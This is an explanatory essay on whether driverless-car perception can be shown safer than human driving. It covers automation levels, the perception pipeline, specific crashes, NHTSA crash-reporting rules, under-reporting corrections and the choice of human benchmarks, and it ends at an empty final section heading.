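# Whether self-driving perception can be shown safer than human drivers when its behaviour cannot be fully specified

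## What perception does in a driverless car, and the argument to be tested

A driverless car is a road vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has the longest record. It opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. By February 2026 it reported a total of nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also run robotaxis.

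Perception is the part of an ADS that uses sensor data to estimate which objects are around the vehicle, where they are and how they are moving. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing rules for it, and nobody can list everything it should recognise. Driverless fleets have driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. But a crash rate measures the performance of the whole vehicle on roads it has already driven, so using it to support a claim about perception in future situations requires an argument of several steps.

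### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The usual scale of driving automation comes from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full driving automation). A level describes the feature running at a given moment and the role its design gives to the human. Adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature, so someone who stops watching the road while using it is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

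For crash statistics, the important division is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, which includes General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, a person must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. At Level 3, the person may stop supervising in specified conditions but must respond to a request to intervene. A Level 4 system, such as Waymo's, needs no human supervision within its stated conditions. Level 5 systems, which would drive under all conditions, do not yet exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body.

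Driver assistance is a separate question because Level 2 crash records reflect both the software and the person supervising it, so they do not cleanly measure what the software would do alone. If the software misses a pedestrian and the person brakes in time, no crash is recorded. If the person has stopped paying attention, which IIHS links to the monotony of supervising, the crash may be due as much to that inattention as to the software.

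Below Level 5, an ADS works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Limits in perception often set the ODD's boundary. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla extended its robotaxi hours in Austin only to 11 p.m., and that Elon Musk, asked why not later, mentioned pets that are hard to see in the dark. A fleet that stops at 11 p.m. builds up no driving record for the hours after midnight.

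### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a car is passing a parked van at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs v²/2a, or about 4.1 metres, to stop. Each half-second between the pedestrian's first appearance and the start of braking adds 3.8 metres, so a short delay in the software can nearly double the stopping distance.

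Before Waymo operates in a new area, it maps the lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks, and the car finds its position by matching live sensor data to that map. The car has three main kinds of sensor: lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by timing the return of laser pulses, and many pulses together produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves, works well in bad weather and measures speed. Cameras capture the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a temporary sign. Waymo (2021) describes these roles for the company's fifth-generation hardware, and Waymo (2026) describes the same roles for the sixth, which also has microphones to detect sirens.

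While the van completely hides the pedestrian, the cameras and lidar cannot detect her, but the software can still allow for someone being there. In Waymo's examples, the system continues to treat a car that disappears behind a truck as possibly present, and it slows down for a blind curve.

A pedestrian's foot and shoulder appear past the van's bumper. In the detection step, the software registers a separate object from lidar points and camera pixels that no longer belong to the van. Sensor fusion matches data from the different sensors to give that patch of pixels a distance. Classification assigns the object to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Tracking links successive detections to work out the object's heading and speed. Prediction uses the category and the track to propose paths that the pedestrian might follow over the next moments. Planning chooses a path and speed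 for the car that avoid those paths, and the last step sends the command to the brakes.

Perception can fail even when the sensors work perfectly. In Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "unknown object" and "vehicle" before classifying her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact.

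Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her tracking history. Without a history, it mostly treated her as stationary, and when a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do to guard against false alarms. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down until about a second before the collision.

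All this happened inside the ODD. Uber allowed testing in the area at up to 45 mph, by day or night, on mapped roads other than highways, and excluded only heavy rain and snow. The company later changed the software to keep an object's track when its category changes. The system was experimental and is now old, so its failure doesn't show how well current fleets perform. It does show that detecting a pedestrian is very weak evidence that a car's perception worked.

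### What the car learns from data

Rules such as the one that erased the track were design choices. Since then, developers have used machine learning for more of the chain. By 2021 Waymo was using machine-learned models in perception, behaviour prediction and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more unified system with three large learned parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. A "world decoder" uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

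In the van scene, everything from detection to planning involves learned software, while the sensors and brakes are more conventional engineering. Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory from the learned model, though it is unclear from its post how much of that layer is itself learned.

Training may determine even the form in which the software describes an object. Programmers once chose by hand what to record, such as the type of vehicle, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov on the limits of such lists: "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer." Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as one network for the whole driving task. Waymo keeps distinct modules but trains them together,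 so errors in the final driving decision also adjust the perception module. Distinct modules make it easier to gather evidence about perception, because engineers who know what was in a scene can compare it with the encoder's list of objects without waiting for a crash.

The basic method for training perception is supervised learning. People or software label recorded sensor data, marking one patch as a pedestrian and another as a truck. Training then adjusts the numbers inside a network f to minimise the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is the sensor data, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between the network's output and the label. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so perception has no complete specification, which would state the right output for every input it may receive.

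*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts, describes what can go wrong in training. Wrong labels can teach the network systematic errors, and they also distort any test that relies on them. The network gets little practice with rare objects, such as wheelchair users, who appear in the data far less often than people on foot. It gets none with objects that did not exist when the engineers collected the data, so a network trained before electric scooters existed would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. The penalty for an error may also not reflect how dangerous the error is. Cross-entropy, a standard choice, depends only on the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so mistaking a person for road surface may be penalised no more than mistaking a bus for a truck,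 unless the engineers add weights.

Training also continues after the cars are on the road. Waymo describes a loop in which software flags poor driving from the fleet, engineers turn it into new training data, and an improved version is released after simulation and safety review. A record of many millions of miles therefore combines the driving of many versions. The sixth-generation system, which Waymo intends for a range of places including those with extreme winter weather, has new cameras, and fewer than half as many as the fifth. It builds on experience from the older miles, but earlier versions of the system drove them.

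A software update may not fix the fault it targets. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars could pass school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that regulators later asked whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it.

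### Wrong outputs and harmful ones

A perception error does not always cause harm. Abrecht and colleagues use the terms of ISO 21448, an industry safety standard that distinguishes an "output insufficiency" (a wrong or inadequate output from a component) from hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Suppose a car approaches an unfamiliar sign that requires drivers to stop. If its perception network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car still stops and the error does no harm, but if the network fails to recognise the sign at all, the car may drive on.

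The same goes for the pedestrian by the van. If the perception system classifies her as a cyclist, the car may brake just as hard. If it detects her a second late, the car travels another 7.6 metres before it starts to slow. If it never detects her, she may still see the car and step back, and then the worst of the three errors does not appear in the crash record.

A car can also hit someone its sensors detected at once. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, ran out between stopped vehicles near a school and into the path of a Waymo car. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), puts the car's speed at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone and describes the child's injuries as minor. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as she began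 to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opens an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. Even if Waymo is right about the detection, the car might have been going too fast for a street full of children, which would be a planning fault that better perception would not have fixed.

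Sometimes a person is part of the system. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistance agent, an employee who advises the car from elsewhere, to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) recounts the event from the accident investigators' preliminary findings. Nobody was hurt, so a count of crashes would omit it.

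### The argument in four premises

Waymo opens the 2025 account of its learned models with the fleet's crash record. The move is a natural one, from how seldom the cars crash to how good the software inside them must be. Whether the cars crash less often, and by more than luck would explain, is a matter of careful counting. The further steps, from the car to one of its components and from past miles to future ones, are harder, because more driving on the same streets does little to support them. Spelled out, the case that a driverless car's perception is safer than a human driver's has four premises:

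1. In matched conditions, the vehicle has fewer harmful crashes per mile than human drivers. This fails if the two sides count different events as crashes, or if the human drivers in the comparison face harder roads, hours or weather.

2. The difference is too large to be chance. This fails if the fleet has driven too few miles for the rarest and worst crashes, deaths above all, to show a reliable rate.

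3. The record supports a conclusion about perception, and not only about the vehicle as a whole. This fails if low speeds, cautious planning, remote helpers or the quick reactions of other road users make up for perception errors that would otherwise cause crashes.

4. The result holds for situations, places and software versions outside the record. This fails if a new city, a snowfall, an unfamiliar kind of road user or a software update brings out errors that the earlier miles gave no chance to appear.

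## What counts as a crash and how miles are counted

Premise 1 compares two crash rates, each the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. For a driverless fleet, the crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal government, sometimes for damage as minor as a scratch. For human drivers, they come mostly from police reports, and the police never hear about most minor collisions. Raw counts therefore tend to make a fleet look worse than it is. Researchers can correct for this in different ways, and some of their choices change the result of the comparison.

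### What companies must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies named in its Standing General Order (SGO) to report crashes. The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The order applies if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A car that touched nothing still counts as involved if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to someone else's collision.

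NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required companies to report every such crash of an ADS vehicle on a public road, whatever the damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, keeps the definition of a crash but narrows which crashes companies must report. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or led to a tow. It must report other crashes monthly if it expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. For damage below $1,000, it must report only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

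The reports that disappear are mainly of low-damage bumps from other drivers. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. It accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, and it still receives reports of the more severe cases. But a chart of total SGO reports that runs across June 2025 could show a drop unrelated to how the cars drive.

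The amendment also leaves a small gap in the injury count. Suppose a driver taps the back of a stopped robotaxi and does $500 of damage, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital. As worded, the 2025 order doesn't require the company to report this crash. Waymo says on its safety data page that companies must report every crash with an alleged injury, which fits the older order better than the current one. Waymo may well keep reporting such cases, but researchers can't assume every operator does.

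Many of the reported contacts are very slight. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its SGO crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. There is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers, because nobody measures most of their scrapes.

### What human drivers leave unreported

According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a crash may go unreported to the police because the drivers settle privately, no other vehicle is involved, the damage is too small for the law to require a report, or an injury becomes apparent only later. The National Academies also note that the police are more likely to learn of fatal and serious crashes than of minor ones.

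Waymo takes its correction for unreported crashes from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a study for NHTSA. According to Waymo, the study estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives the study's estimate as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The correction divides the reported human crash rate by the share of crashes that drivers report, so it multiplies the rate by 2.5 if 60% go unreported and by 3.3 if 69.7% do. An NHTSA telephone survey completed in 2010 put the unreported share of all crashes at only about 30%.

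This makes property-damage crashes a poor basis for comparison, although they made up 4.2 million of the 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2022*.

The correction for injury crashes is smaller, at 32%. Waymo's page gives a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. That figure already includes the correction, so the rate from police reports alone is 3.77 × 0.68, or about 2.56. Waymo's own rate is 0.67.

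- With the correction, Waymo's rate is 1 − 0.67/3.77, or 82%, lower than the benchmark.
- Without it, Waymo's rate is 1 − 0.67/2.56, or about 74%, lower.

Most of the difference would remain even if human drivers reported every injury crash, which is unrealistic. If they reported only half, the benchmark would rise to about 5.1 and the reduction to 87%. The correction therefore affects the size of the result much more than its direction. The published error bars leave out the uncertainty in this correction. Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put a confidence interval on the 32%, and that under-reporting may differ from city to city.

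### Four ways to set the threshold

The usual remedy is to count only crashes serious enough for both kinds of record to capture reasonably well. Four thresholds are common, and each protects against different errors.

| Outcome | A crash counts if | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | a driver would normally report it to the police | leaves plenty of crashes to analyse | someone must judge each company report, and human drivers don't always report |
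| Any injury | anyone in the crash has a reported injury | includes people outside the car | depends on the under-reporting correction, and an empty car has no occupants to hurt |
| Airbag deployment | an airbag fires in any vehicle involved | needs no judgement about injuries and doesn't depend on having passengers | can miss harm to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Serious injury or worse | the police record an incapacitating or fatal injury | suffers least from under-reporting | such crashes are rare |

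Waymo corrects only the injury benchmark for under-reporting. It leaves the airbag benchmark uncorrected because it knows of no under-reporting estimate for those crashes, and it uses the police-recorded figure for serious injuries. Human drivers probably report a smaller share of both kinds of crash than fleets do, so the missing corrections should make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

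The serious-injury count may be biased in the other direction. Waymo starts with crashes whose SGO reports allege a serious or fatal injury, requests the police reports, and counts the crashes in which the police also recorded one. A crash that the company reported as "moderate" is therefore left out even if the police recorded a serious injury. If the police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. Both steps can only lower the fleet's count, and one or two missing cases would matter when a fleet has very few serious crashes.

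Police databases don't count a vehicle that made no contact in a crash, and they treat a properly parked car as a fixed object. Waymo therefore leaves its own cars out of the comparison in both situations, even though the SGO may require a report.

### Crashes, crashed vehicles and miles

If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Official summaries often give the first rate, crashes per mile. A fleet's statistics give the second, the number of its vehicles that crashed divided by the fleet's total miles.

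In 2022, the US had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers if compared with the crash rate of 1.9, but about a quarter better if properly compared with the vehicle rate of 3.3. Waymo's incidents per million miles (IPMM) are vehicle-level rates for both its fleet and human drivers, so its 0.67 and 3.77 are in the same units.

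The miles must also come from the same driving as the crashes. Waymo counts only miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle, which it calls rider-only miles, and only the crashes that happened during them. Its human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. If a fleet counted test miles driven with a safety driver but left out the crashes during those miles, its crash rate would fall without the fleet being safer.

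Companies sometimes quote miles per crash, which is the inverse of crashes per mile and is easy to misread. Waymo uses an example from RAVE, a checklist of good practice for such studies. One system averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

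### Fleets that publish no mileage

Nobody outside the company can calculate any of these rates for most operators. NHTSA's web page for the crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, states that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. If two operators each report 50 crashes, one may have driven 5 million miles and the other 50 million. The first would then have 10 crashes per million miles and the second would have 1, but the data would show the same number of crashes for both.

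Waymo publishes its mileage city by city, which is a major reason it dominates this field of research. In the 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to include total fleet mileage in the SGO. The agency describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and says it can ask a company for mileage during an investigation. That may suit a regulator looking for defects, but outsiders cannot test premise 1 for a company that does not publish its mileage.

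### Comparing types of crash instead of rates

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage by studying what type of crash occurred, given that one happened. This requires only crash reports, so the analysis can cover every company that files them. The paper is a single-author preprint, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the crashes from the companies' written narratives.

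Jang began with 3,773 SGO filings and removed superseded versions, duplicates, parking-lot incidents, and cases in which the ADS was not engaged or no crash occurred. This left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. The human data come from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. Those data so far end in 2024, so the comparison uses only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024.

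Most of those 828 incidents were probably too minor for a police report. Jang uses two tests to find the rest. A crash passes the first, a severity threshold, if it caused at least a suspected minor injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow. For the second, the language model judges whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, answering yes, maybe or no from a written list of criteria. Depending on how strictly Jang defines each test, between 103 and 295 incidents pass, or 12% to 36%. Comparing all SGO incidents with police-reported human crashes therefore mostly means comparing different kinds of event.

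Jang claims a difference between driverless and human crashes only if it appears under both tests, and two differences do. The share of driverless crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, is 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole or running off the road, the ratio is 0.19 to 0.56.

These figures are shares of all crashes, so they can fall simply because a fleet has more crashes of other kinds. If human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles, 2 of them single-vehicle, then a fleet with 4 crashes per million miles, 0.2 of them single-vehicle, has a quarter of the human share. A fleet with 40 crashes per million miles, 2 of them single-vehicle, has the same share as the first fleet, although it crashes four times as often as people do. Jang's method gives both fleets the same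 result, and Jang states that it complements studies of crash rates and does not replace them.

Jang compares how often vehicles strike and are struck in rear-end crashes. Among human drivers, every striking vehicle has a struck one, so the ratio of striking to struck is 1. For driverless vehicles in crashes above the severity floor, the ratio is 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times they are struck, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.05 to 0.23. Without the largest operator, the ratio is 0.143, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.45, so the evidence about other companies is weak.

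This ratio relies on quasi-induced exposure, a method that uses the number of times other drivers hit a vehicle to estimate how much it drives. If driverless cars are hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang checks for this and finds that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of their rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is only mildly reassuring, because a car that brakes too sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

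### Towing and the meaning of "driverless"

Some apparent differences in the SGO data come from how companies run their fleets and fill in the form. In Jang's full set of incidents, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Fleet operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the only problem is a sensor knocked out of place, so a tow is weaker evidence of serious damage for these cars than it usually is.

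The choice of which tows count can create a spurious finding. When any tow meets the severity threshold, reversing crashes appear 10.3 times as common among driverless crashes as among human ones, and same-direction sideswipes appear 2.2 times as common. When only a tow of the other party's vehicle counts, no reversing crashes remain and sideswipes are only 0.34 times as common.

Companies also report driverless cars differently. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver or operator, whereas Cruise, the former General Motors robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" gives 456 incidents for 2021 to 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576, of which 79% are Waymo's, but a remote operator may have been steering in some of the added incidents. Jang reports results under both definitions, and the two main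 differences hold under each.

### How far to trust the language model

Jang checked the model's answers against the SGO form's structured fields, which the model had not been given. The model was right at least 95% of the time on airbags, tows and injury severity, but only 74% of the time on crash type. It correctly labelled all 59 crashes that the fields identify as single-vehicle, but it also gave that label to some others, so the true share of single-vehicle crashes is probably even lower than Jang's headline figures.

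The finding on turns across another vehicle's path is less certain, because the form doesn't show which way the vehicles were heading. As a check that doesn't rely on the model, Jang deliberately overcounted by including every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. In most versions of this check, the driverless share was still lower, at 0.57 to 0.82 times the human share. But when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions the fleets drive in, the driverless share was higher, at 1.24 and 1.35 times the human share. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whom Jang cites, found that automated vehicles were more likely than human-driven ones to crash while turning, though they mixed ADS with driver-assistance systems and addressed a different statistical question.

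The model correctly identified which vehicle hit the other in 87% of the incidents that Jang could check, but in only 7 of the 26 where the recorded contact areas show that the automated car did the striking. Companies write the narratives, and Jang concludes that their framing influenced the model's output, even though the model was instructed to use contact geometry alone. Jang therefore used the structured fields for the rear-end ratio.

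Narratives also leave things out. The form lists a police agency in 512 incidents, but the model judged 46% of those not reportable because the narrative never mentions the police. The model's answer also changed in about 18% of cases when Jang made edits that are irrelevant under the criteria, such as changing the operator's name. These weaknesses matter most for the police-reportable outcome, which depends on a person or software reading the companies' own descriptions.

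### Crashes with nobody in the car

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while a robotaxi is often empty on its way to a passenger or a charger. The same impact may therefore injure a human driver but hurt nobody in a robotaxi. Jang finds that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car, close to the IIHS estimate of about 48%.

In Jang's data, 66% of the human crashes involved an injury, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. The figure was 44% for driverless crashes with someone in the car, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This comparison is still imperfect because trips with passengers may follow different routes, at different times and speeds, from trips without them.

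Waymo replies that its injury measure includes people outside the car, whom an empty robotaxi can still hurt. It adds that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fires show a similar reduction. The airbag comparison is the stronger point because empty cars do not distort it.

A rough calculation supports Waymo's view. If all driverless crashes were as likely to cause an injury as the occupied ones in Jang's data, injury crashes would rise by a factor of 0.438/0.281, or about 1.56. Waymo's rate would then go from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the corrected human benchmark and 59% below the uncorrected one. These figures are approximate because the two datasets cover different years and different selections of crashes, but empty cars seem to explain a modest part of Waymo's advantage on injuries. That part benefits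 the public, but it doesn't come from better perception or driving.

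## Which human driver is the standard

Even when human and self-driving crash rates count the same kinds of crash, the human rate depends on which drivers it includes. The drivers in one county include commuters in new cars, tired ride-hailing drivers and drunk drivers. The human benchmark in Waymo's headline figures includes all of them, which some people think makes the standard too easy. Several stricter standards exist, but most lack either the crash data or the mileage data needed to calculate a rate.

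### Five candidates

| Standard | Question it answers | Crash and mileage data |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers in the area | Are there fewer crashes than if local people had driven the same miles? | Public records supply both |
| Drivers of recent vehicles | Does the fleet still do better against modern cars? | Insurers hold claims by model year |
| Ride-hailing drivers | Is a robotaxi safer than the service it competes with? | A few private datasets |
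| Sober, attentive drivers | Is the fleet safer than a person driving properly? | Police record some impairment in crashes, but nobody measures sober miles |
| An idealised driver | Would a very good driver have avoided this particular crash? | None, because the driver is a computer model |

Waymo calls the crash rate for all drivers the "status quo". Researchers can break down police-reported crashes and government mileage estimates by county and road type, but the mileage data rarely show who was driving or what condition the driver was in.

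When a robotaxi is compared with cars of every age, some of any safety benefit may come from the newer car rather than the driving software. Insurers can check this because they know the model year of the cars they cover. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo includes a separate benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which had somewhat lower claims rates than all vehicles combined.

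Ride-hailing drivers are the nearest human equivalent of a robotaxi. Cruise compared its cars' first million miles with more than 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. The human drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, or about 65 times per million miles. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo researchers, reports only 5.86 crashed vehicles per million miles from the city's police records. Most of the gap is presumably due to minor collisions that were never reported to the police.

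Chen and Shladover (2024) argue in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that choices in the analysis behind the ride-hail figure made ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it is. The figure's developers merged two overlapping datasets using assumptions that were not conservative. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Waymo knows of no public data on ride-hail crashes and miles that covers a wide range of outcomes.

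Calculating a crash rate for sober drivers requires knowing how many miles they drive, including on trips without a crash. Police reports identify some of the drunk drivers who crash, but they don't record that mileage.

### NIEON, a model of an attentive driver

Waymo has long wanted a standard above the average driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the aim as a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver". According to the paper, a driving test would not provide such a benchmark because its on-road part covers basic skills in normal driving but not emergencies.

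Waymo (2022) introduced a more exact version called NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. A conflict is a situation that will probably end in a crash unless someone brakes or steers away. One part of the model determines when the driver responds, and another determines the evasive action.

*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, develops the timing part. Traditional estimates of response time come from controlled experiments, which measure it from the appearance of a signal. Real traffic often has no clear signal, and people's response times depend on the situation. In the model, response time therefore starts when something surprises the driver, meaning that events begin to depart from what the driver expected, and its length depends on how the situation then develops.

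An attentive driver's response time depends on how quickly events contradict the driver's expectations, so no single fixed time fits every case. If the car ahead brakes hard, the contradiction is almost immediate and the driver responds quickly. A car creeping forward on a side road may only be edging out for a better view, so the driver has good reason to carry on until it is clearly pulling out. Measured from the car's first movement, this response takes longer, although the driver is just as alert.

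Waymo can put NIEON into a simulated conflict in place of its own software and compare the results, as it has done with reconstructions of fatal crashes. But this doesn't produce a crash rate per mile, which is the product of two quantities:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

NIEON provides only the share of conflicts that end in a crash. The simulations keep the automated car's behaviour before the conflict, including any caution or lack of it. Suppose a fleet enters 10 conflicts per million miles and crashes in 2 of them, while NIEON crashes in 3 of the same 10. The fleet looks better than NIEON, even though an attentive person who slowed down earlier might have entered only 4 of those conflicts and crashed in 1.

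Crash records can't supply the missing number either. Waymo points out that drivers are not always in the NIEON state, so nobody knows how many miles they drive in it.

The same limit may apply to Waymo's 14 mph estimate for an attentive driver in the Santa Monica collision. If the model that produced it also started from the Waymo car's own speed, it could not show whether a careful driver would have been driving more slowly.

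Waymo and Delft University of Technology have since published a successor, ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo (2026) describes it as a model of a "careful, competent" driver, which is close to the wording of Britain's legal standard. ReD simulates how the driver updates beliefs about other road users and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike NIEON, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict.

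ReD needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. Academics can use the research code under a non-commercial licence. To get a crash rate from ReD, however, researchers would have to simulate a representative sample of ordinary driving, not just a large set of conflicts, and the other road users would have to behave realistically.

### Matching the places where the fleet drives

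For a rate per mile, researchers therefore mostly use all human drivers and try to match the places where the self-driving cars operate. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on roads other than freeways, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. The national average would be about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's.

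Waymo's researchers first published benchmarks for whole counties. But crash rates also vary within a county, and a robotaxi fleet goes where its customers are. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres on average. For each cell s, they calculated a human crash rate λₛ by dividing the number of crashed vehicles by the miles people drove there. The benchmark is then

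B = Σ wₛ λₛ

where wₛ is the share of the fleet's miles that it drove in cell s. B estimates the crash rate that human drivers would have if they spread their miles across the map as the fleet does.

A hypothetical city with two areas shows the effect. Human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They drive 20% of their miles downtown, while the self-driving fleet drives 70% of its miles there.

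- With the human split, the benchmark is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.
- With the fleet's split, it is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8.

If the fleet has 1.5 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is 46% below the first benchmark and 69% below the second. The second figure is fairer because the first compares a mostly downtown fleet with mostly suburban drivers.

Matching can also reduce a fleet's measured advantage. If this fleet drove only 10% of its miles downtown, its benchmark would be 2.4 and its advantage would shrink to 38%. Something similar happened in San Francisco, where Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 miles around the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer human crashes per mile than other parts of the city. Matching lowered the benchmark at first and raised it only after the service expanded. Chen and colleagues call their benchmark "dynamic" because its weights must change with where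 the fleet drives.

By June 2024, when Waymo had driven 21.9 million rider-only miles in three counties, the adjustment mostly favoured Waymo. It raised the benchmark for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 in San Francisco, a factor of 1.38, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in the Phoenix area, a factor of 1.14. In Los Angeles, the factor was 1.21 for police-reported crashes but 0.99 for serious injuries, which is no clear change.

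The adjustment matters less when the fleet's crash rate is far below the human rate. Waymo's safety data page, which uses matched benchmarks, lists 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco for the fleet and 6.71 for human drivers, a 90% reduction. The 2024 factor for injury crashes there was also 1.38. Dividing the human rate by 1.38 gives about 4.9, which still leaves an 86% reduction.

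The cells are coarse because the traffic data don't cover every local road and police records of crash locations are imprecise. Within a cell, the method assigns the same risk to a quiet residential street and the busy road beside it. Chen and colleagues expect coarse cells to pull the benchmark towards the unmatched figure. Where matching raises the benchmark, coarse cells would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

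### What the matching leaves out

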